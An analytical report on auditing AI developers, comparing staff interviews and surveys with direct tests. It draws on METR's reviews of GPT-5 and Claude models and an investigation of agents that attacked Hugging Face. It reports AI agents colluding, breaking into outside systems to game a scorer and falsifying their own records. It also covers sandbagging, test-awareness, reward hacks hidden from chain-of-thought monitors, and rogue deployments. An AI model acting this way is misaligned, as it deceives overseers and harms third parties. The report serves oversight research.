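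Before testing starts, the auditor could also ask staff to list every weakness they know of. If the testers then found ten weaknesses and eight were on the list, the auditor could put some trust in what staff say about the parts nobody had time to test. If only one was on the list, the auditor would have reason to distrust any assurance about those parts, even without suspecting anyone of lying.

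### Investigating an incident from transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks in a test of hacking skills, and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

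OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days of work at the company's offices, but the work took six days over three visits, mainly because the first sets of data were incomplete. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search for any transcript that showed contact with the agents' main message board. In all, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

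To check whether anything important was missing, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use this method whenever a developer holds two records of the same events, because comparing them will reveal events missing from one. In this case OpenAI supplied both records, so the check can't fully rule out omissions.

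The transcripts contained the agents' chains of thought, which explained much that staff could only have guessed at. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the attack to help the other agents cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The investigators also learned that the agents had misunderstood how the scoring worked.

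However, direct access to records did not remove the need for trust. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but could not rule out subtler ones.

There was also far too much text for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and produced over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

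The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, so they could not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for each dataset because they could not search its infrastructure themselves. They saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but they relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had done so.

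The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to understand how the company had assembled the data. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, and the investigators could hardly have learned it from the transcripts of one week in July. But they could not follow this promising lead, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained the main model.

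### What the finished model does not show

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An auditor who examined only the models that OpenAI was about to sell would not have tested it. Wijk and colleagues add that, according to a presentation by OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. An auditor who asked in June whether agents were doing anything unexpected in training might have learned of this, if anyone had noticed it by then.

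Google has published an example that bears on the question about hidden reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. To estimate how training on the chain of thought affects a model, Google analysed an existing training run that had put pressure on the written reasoning. It looked at reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google found these changes over the course of the run:

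- Words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

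An auditor who read only the chain of thought would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, there were roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80.

A careful test of the finished model could have revealed part of this. The auditor could look for shortcuts in the solutions and check how many the model mentioned in its reasoning. That would give a figure near 36% but would not explain it. Some shortcuts went unmentioned even at the start of the run, so the auditor could not tell whether the model had always left out this many or whether training had made it mention fewer. Google could tell because it had the earlier stages of training and another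 run for comparison.

This was also a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so no test of Gemini 4 Argon, the model that Google released, could have uncovered it. An auditor would have needed the training records or a staff member who knew about the run, and even then the wording of the question would have mattered. If the auditor had asked only about Argon's training, an engineer could have answered truthfully without mentioning this run. A better question would have been "Did training put pressure on the chain of thought in any run, including small experiments?"

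Tests can also miss behaviour that depends on the model's circumstances. One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. Chatting with it rarely exposed this, because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent then tried the same claim and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

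A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it thinks someone is assessing it. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. An auditor can read logs of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Staff can say whether the developer trained the model on tasks that resemble the auditor's tests, and whether they have seen it remark in its reasoning that a task looks artificial.

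### Choosing between tests and testimony

The table sorts some questions an auditor might ask by the evidence likely to answer them best. "Direct access" includes the developer's records as well as tests.

| Question | Best evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent get around the monitoring? | Direct access | Testers at two companies found weaknesses that nobody had known about |
| What did the agents do during an incident, and what reasons did they write down? | Direct access | Nobody could recall or observe thousands of hours of agent activity |
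| What text did a particular grader receive? | Direct access | A sample of the input settles it |
| Which prototypes, side experiments and abandoned runs should the auditor know about? | Testimony | The released model may contain no trace of them, and an outsider may not know what to search for |
| Why did a team decide that a strange result was harmless? | Testimony | Records often omit the reasons for a decision |
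| Does the model have a hidden aim? | Both | Staff can suggest what to suspect, and tests can check it |
| Can the auditor trust the chain of thought? | Both | Staff and records show what training rewarded, and tests show how much the reasoning leaves out |
| Has the developer supplied all the relevant data? | Both | Staff can explain how they selected it, and a random sample can expose gaps |

Even where testimony is the best starting point, auditors should check what staff say against files or tests, where possible, before drawing conclusions from it.

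When a question needs both interviews and tests, interviewing first usually makes sense, because the answers can narrow a search that might otherwise take weeks. But if the auditor tests only what staff suggest, the tests will miss problems the staff have overlooked. The auditor should therefore reserve part of the testing time for ideas that did not come from the company's staff, and plan that part before the first interview.

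## Audits of AI companies that included staff interviews

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident could compare what OpenAI's staff told them with transcripts of the events. An auditor who asks how a company trained a model, or how fast its research is moving, often has less to check the answers against. METR faced this problem in four assessments published between August 2025 and November 2026. It sent OpenAI a checklist about GPT-5, questioned Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 in writing and in interviews, gave a questionnaire to four companies, and later interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees about the pace of research.

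### The assumptions behind the GPT-5 tests

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI summarises the results in its GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to deceive researchers strategically about its abilities, to sabotage their work, or to copy itself and survive outside human control. METR expected the same of slightly more capable successors.

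These conclusions rested mainly on a measurement of how long a software task GPT-5 could complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, it was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR considered GPT-5's abilities far too limited to pose any of the dangers on its list.

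A model that recognises a test can do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR used another model, o4-mini, to read GPT-5's reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly identified the test environment. METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures, and accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. It argued that GPT-5 was very unlikely to be capable enough, because faking the results undetected would have required a sudden jump beyond earlier models.

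The tests could not establish whether there had been such a jump, because a model capable of faking its results might have faked those too, so METR asked OpenAI. The table lists the three assumptions METR considered important and OpenAI's answers, as the system card summarises them. "Effective compute" measures training effort, counting better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
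|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought |
| The model was not much better than existing models at sandbagging or sabotaging research | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective compute, and there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume |
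| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen | No known evidence directly contradicted the main results, and no known technique or internal tool drastically improved the model's performance |

METR's tests could not rule out that training had taught GPT-5 to hide its reasoning, in which case the 789 runs without clear signs of sandbagging would have been weak evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging. The tests also could not rule out that OpenAI's staff had a tool that made the model far more capable, which would have made METR's time-horizon estimate of 2 hours 15 minutes too low.

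OpenAI's assertion that it did not suppress any abilities is a statement about what the company did. Its assertion that it knows of no contradictory evidence is weaker, because it could be true even if nobody had looked for any. The word "direct" also does not rule out indirect pressure, for example from a grader that scored whole transcripts for another purpose. OpenAI's full answers may have been more precise, but the public cannot tell, because METR redacted the specific language of the checklist from its report. Sato, commenting on METR's behalf, wrote that METR also redacted some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that no redaction affected the conclusions.

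METR believed that the background information had made it much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations of unreleased models. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better evaluation methods had made the evaluation more meaningful. Neither METR nor Barnes cited a case where OpenAI's answers had reversed a finding, and the system card does not mention anyone checking the answers against OpenAI's records.

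METR also noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company or be stolen before its release. An auditor can interview staff during training, when there may be no finished model to test.

### What the checklist asks

Two months later, METR published a full checklist in an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), describing it as similar to the one for GPT-5. The developer says whether it can confirm each assumption and adds a brief explanation. The table paraphrases each of the main items and gives the likely consequence if it were false.

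| Assumption to confirm | If it were false |
|---|---|
| No training aimed to reduce a dangerous ability silently, or would predictably have done so | Low scores could come from suppression that somebody might later undo |
| The model has no surprising features that METR does not know about, such as learning during use or a scratchpad that many copies share | METR would have tested a weaker system than the one in use |
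| The model does not do enough hidden computation between visible words to reason about complex behaviour such as sandbagging | Its important reasoning might never appear in the text |
| There is no known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear, faithful or innocent | Reading it could give false reassurance |
| Nobody has seen the model sandbag at any stage of training, and the developer ran monitoring that should have detected this | A habit of sandbagging could affect every test |
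| METR's access and information are enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | The scores would be underestimates |
| The developer has not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential | The assessment could fail for a reason the checklist does not mention |

The item on the chain of thought requires the developer to confirm that the model learned its reasoning from its original text data and from rewards for results, that nobody summarised or altered the reasoning, and that the developer never directly trained it to be readable or to win human approval. The item also covers penalties for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour, which a developer might introduce to discourage such behaviour.

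The item on sandbagging is particularly well designed because developers can confirm it only if they have monitored for sandbagging. Without that requirement, a company that had never looked could truthfully say that nobody had seen any. An auditor could improve the items that begin "there is no known reason" by adding a similar requirement.

### Questions about Claude Opus 4

METR used this checklist to critique a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned, autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

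METR started work on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October. METR had a joint Slack channel with Anthropic staff and saw much more than the checklist answers:

- the report without redactions;
- a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team;
- sample data from earlier alignment tests;
- internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy.

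Anthropic also allowed METR to ask Apollo Research what it had observed in an early version of Opus 4. METR could use its own earlier measurements of Claude models too.

After reading the documents and the checklist answers, METR asked for more detail about five matters. Some replies came in writing and others in calls with staff.

| Matter | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|
| How accurate its monitoring was | Evidence about the checks it had made. METR considered testing the monitors with its own dataset, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the behaviours in it were too different |
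| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic did about it | Further evidence |
| How much effective compute had grown between models | A little about its method at first, and later more detail about the calculation. METR could not directly verify the estimates |
| How far training pressure could have made the chain of thought harder to monitor | A correction to its checklist answer |
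| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on | A statement that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage |

METR also asked to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to check whether the company had misrepresented anything. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subjects, and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one conversations. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee this way. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between this person's beliefs and Anthropic's answers.

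This was a sound way to test the answers, because someone who had not read them could not repeat them. How much one such interview adds depends on the kind of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and that no employee would contradict a correct one. If a wrong answer would be a lie by the company, an employee might still agree with it 40% of the time, and agreement would lower the probability of error from 10% to about 4%. If a wrong answer would come from a misunderstanding shared by the whole company, the employee might agree with it 80% of the time, and agreement would lower the probability only to about 8%.

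METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers. This could deter a company from lying, since employees who knew an answer was false might object. But each employee who reads the answers becomes less useful as an independent witness. An auditor could get both benefits by interviewing employees first and having the company circulate its answers afterwards.

### The wrong answer about training pressure

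Anthropic first answered on the checklist that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside Anthropic about how its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor, and said its own follow-up questions had helped the company notice the error.

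This closely resembles the example of an engineer who answers "no" without knowing. Anthropic's staff were replying in writing to a precise item and had time to consult colleagues, but they still got it wrong. The error came to light because METR asked how much pressure there had been and Anthropic had to look into its own training to reply, not because METR noticed a contradiction or judged anyone's manner. A question about how much something happened is harder to answer from general belief than a question about whether it happened.

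The correction affected METR's assessment. One of Anthropic's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to put a misaligned aim into words. It might act on the aim intuitively, or reinforcement learning might have taught the model not to mention the aim. METR considered this especially plausible where training had pushed a model to hide misaligned reasoning. Citing Anthropic's checklist answers, it wrote that this had happened "to a limited extent" with these models.

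METR rated this as a significant issue. It also thought Anthropic had overstated its evidence that the models had not learned to conceal reward hacking. Anthropic had trained against the hacks it caught, which could have rewarded a model for avoiding detection. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. With a more capable model, the same correction might have mattered much more.

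METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 later described how the company had dealt with such pressure in several models. One question to the company led to a corrected report, a stronger objection from the auditor and some public disclosure, results that testing the finished model could hardly have produced.

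The correction also suggests that some of the answers METR didn't pursue may have been wrong. METR asked for more detail in five areas, and at least one of the first answers was wrong. It chose those areas because they mattered or seemed unclear, so one in five isn't an estimate of the error rate for the whole checklist.

### What the falling number of issues means

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. METR counted an issue as significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues in the final version.

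The total fell from 23 issues to 12, but this is only a rough guide to what the exchange achieved. METR notes that some of the 12 issues in the final version were new, so more than 11 of the original issues must have gone. It also notes that Anthropic dealt with other issues that METR had raised orally or in separate messages, and these may not appear in either total.

The fall in the number of issues also doesn't measure what the interviews contributed. Anthropic could resolve some issues by explaining its reasoning more clearly, which improved the report but revealed nothing new about the models. The correction about training pressure did add a fact, and it gave METR a reason to be less confident, so a useful interview can also lengthen the list of issues.

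### Relying on the developer's good faith

When METR published the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. It expected verification to become more important, and admitted that its current practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

In the training-pressure case, Anthropic could have repeated that the pressure was negligible, and METR would have had no training records to contradict it. Anthropic instead investigated and reported an unwelcome result, which is evidence that it was cooperating. The case is also good evidence that follow-up questions work with a cooperative developer, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would expose a dishonest one.

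A dishonest developer could also have misled METR by choosing which documents to share, or by supplying a plausible calculation of effective compute that METR was unable to verify. The structured interviews were the part of the process best suited to detecting this, but METR completed only one. More of these interviews would have helped, as would a sample of the training configuration.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out some technical details, but the company marked each redaction. METR had seen the original and confirmed that the redactions were marked accurately. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and what its internal research had achieved. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence about differences between models, because METR's own conclusions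 depended on it, and Anthropic added a summary. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but made no changes.

### A questionnaire for four companies

A review of one report about one model leaves out much of what a company does. METR (2025) therefore planned to assess each company as a whole, by testing its most advanced models and asking the company for information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial of this approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

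METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It examined whether agents had the means to do this, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving.

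METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to shut down. It probably needed the companies' answers most to assess opportunity, which depends on how each company monitors its agents. METR could compare the answers with system cards and other public documents, and at Anthropic it also had the results of three weeks of onsite testing.

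For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI only had to update the questionnaire answers it had given in the trial. An auditor can also compare a company's answers over time. If a company says in March that it monitors all its agents and in June that it monitors most of them, the auditor can ask what changed.

A questionnaire gives an auditor a single account from the company, so the auditor does not learn whether the people who run the monitoring would describe it the same way as the people who filled in the form. The structured interviews at Anthropic were meant to address this weakness.

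### The right to leave without anyone knowing

Each of the four companies could leave METR's trial silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. Each could also have METR redact or anonymise that information. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that companies removed a number of interesting details that did not meet this standard.

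The four named companies stayed, but because a company could withdraw silently, readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left. If the list of companies METR invited had been public, readers could have treated a withdrawal as bad news.

METR may have had good reasons to accept these terms. A company that can withdraw if the audit goes badly has less to fear from answering frankly, so the auditor may learn more than it could under stricter terms. But the public sees only results the companies were willing to approve.

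METR also describes how its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and calls for clearer standards about what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

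The companies had less control than usual over the public report because none of them had the right to approve it. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response. A month later, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Such agreements partly determine how staff may speak to an assessor, but these terms cover what the assessor may repeat.

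### Interviews about the speed of research

METR's longest interviews with a developer's staff concerned whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided its models for free, mainly for analysing data.

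Anthropic gave METR a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data: measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also examined staff numbers and employee surveys.

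METR still could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

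METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is fairly clear whether a model has succeeded. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3 times the earlier pace. Brinsa notes that not everyone on the team agreed with the main estimate.

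### What came from the data and what came from staff

METR estimated the pace of progress mainly from data, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

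Interviews could not have produced this estimate, because staff might sense that progress has sped up but can hardly tell a rate of 1.3 from a rate of 2 by impression. Scores for newer, unreleased models suggested a lasting change, whereas a reader who looked only at public releases could, as Mowshowitz observes, more easily see a single jump followed by ordinary progress. Staff could have mentioned the unreleased models, but METR needed their scores to include them in the trend.

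The interviews were more useful for explaining the change. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try many more. AI could speed up research in this way, and a rising benchmark score does not show it. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa, who reports both remarks, adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much of the speedup came from AI.

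This disagreement is useful evidence. METR might have attributed too much to AI if it had interviewed only the researcher who emphasised experiments, or too little if it had interviewed only the one who emphasised hiring. It could compare both accounts with staff numbers, but these would not show how much each new employee contributed. The disagreement also suggests that employees were not all repeating a company line, at least on this subject.

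METR had figures on whether faster growth in training compute had caused the acceleration, and was confident that it had not. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed that this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Neither the benchmark scores nor the interviews could establish how much of the acceleration was due to AI, because nobody could observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same months without it.

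Researchers also described "signs of life", meaning early indications that AI might soon make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet do this. The researchers' accounts may be among the most valuable results of the interviews for an auditor who wants early warning, because they concern a change that had barely begun and that benchmarks might not show until later. They are also forecasts by people who work on the technology, and enthusiasm for it could affect their judgment.

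METR treated other reports from employees with more caution. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR considered very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey by Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A poll records only the number, but an interviewer can ask someone who reports a twelvefold gain which tasks became faster and which still take as long as before.

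### When the auditor cannot publish its best evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

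The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can learn that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports, but they cannot follow its analysis of the bottlenecks. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

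The redactions also make it hard to say how much the fifteen interviews contributed. Much of the missing evidence seems, from METR's list, to have been numerical, but researchers may have supplied some of the details about bottlenecks or explained what the measurements meant. The few staff remarks that METR published are probably not a fair sample of what it heard. METR also writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about them.

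Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. This is plausible, since details of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors. However, the material missing in 2026 was central to the case, whereas in the 2025 sabotage review METR thought that Anthropic had withheld only small technical details.

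Readers have to rely on an auditor's judgement, so its independence matters. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor that needs a developer's permission to return has some reason to soften such criticism.

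### One estimate in two versions

During the assessment, METR also read both versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. The public version contained a fairly reassuring statement about the pace of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

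Brinsa compares the public version with the private one. In public, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

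The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, and the private version also leaned towards a lower figure. But the public version left out the uncertainty and stated plainly that the speedup was below a certain level, so readers could not have known how close the estimate was to 2 or that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. Whether or not anyone intended this, it had much the same effect as a true but misleading answer in an interview.

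The difference mattered for METR's assessment of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the later assessment and Anthropic's policy, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

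METR's October estimate does not show that Anthropic's August statement was false, because the two make different comparisons and are two months apart. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what the speed would have been without AI, while METR compared the pace of model improvement with Anthropic's own earlier pace, when staff already had some help from AI. An auditor who hears "not yet by a factor of 2" in an interview should therefore ask what is being compared, what the central estimate is, and how likely the speaker thinks it is that the true figure exceeds 2. Anthropic had answered much of this in its private report, which METR could read.

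## Surveys and questionnaires answered by AI company staff

A developer can also survey its own staff and give an auditor the results. A survey costs little and can reach more people than an auditor has time to interview, but the company chooses the questions and respondents and writes the summary. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. METR later criticised the survey questions in detail.

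### The survey about Claude Opus 4.6

The threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 explains that automated tests could no longer rule out this ability, because the model did too well on most of them. In one test, Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster using experimental scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic had set the limit at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work.

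Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether improvements to scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Its previous surveys had concentrated on heavy users. This time it included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles to get a more typical picture. Anthropic acknowledged that people who have used a model less may not have an informed opinion of it.

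Eleven people said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or, on reflection, thought less of the model's abilities. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

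In their comments, the employees wrote that the model had enough "raw power" but lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans, and lost track of context in large codebases. An auditor could test for each of these weaknesses, for example by giving the model a long task and changing the requirements halfway through.

Anthropic described the case for ruling out the threshold as more tenuous than for any earlier model. It also prepared the sabotage risk report required for a model over the threshold, and already had the required security in place. An error in the survey would therefore probably have made little difference to the safeguards. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also used the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Its summary reads, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and leaves out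 the first answers.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey could not show that dangerous capabilities were very unlikely. One significant objection was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen employees who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same headline result as sixteen who put it at 1%.

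The wording may also have suggested which answer Anthropic expected. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards associated with the threshold, and Anthropic told staff in the first line that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue and did not object to telling staff the purpose. AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional or social pressure, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

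METR also listed the follow-ups as a minor issue, because employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even a neutral follow-up can distort the result if only the employees who gave one of the answers receive it. Suppose 100 employees take a survey, 30 of them really think a replacement is likely, and a fifth of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box.

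| Procedure | "Likely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| What the employees really think | 30 | 70 |
| No follow-up | 38 | 62 |
| Follow-up only with those who answered "likely" | 24 | 76 |
| Follow-up with everyone | 30 | 70 |

In this invented example, the one-sided follow-up corrects the answers of the 14 people who ticked "likely" by mistake but misses the 6 who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. Anthropic had good reason to contact people whose answers were inconsistent, but it could also have looked for the same inconsistencies among the eleven who gave the reassuring answer.

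Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it followed up with never directly answered the question, and that this person "was clearly answering something different" the first time. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR suggested that an accurate summary would have reported that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out "modest", which made the staff's doubts sound stronger than they were. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote an updated version of its review without these two objections.

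METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. If a tenth of Anthropic's technical staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR had other objections that a larger and better-worded survey would not have answered. It doubted that staff can judge such matters accurately, especially how much better a model might become with tools that nobody has built yet. It also thought that Anthropic had asked about too high a threshold. Research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. The danger might therefore exist even if sixteen employees correctly said that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior colleague.

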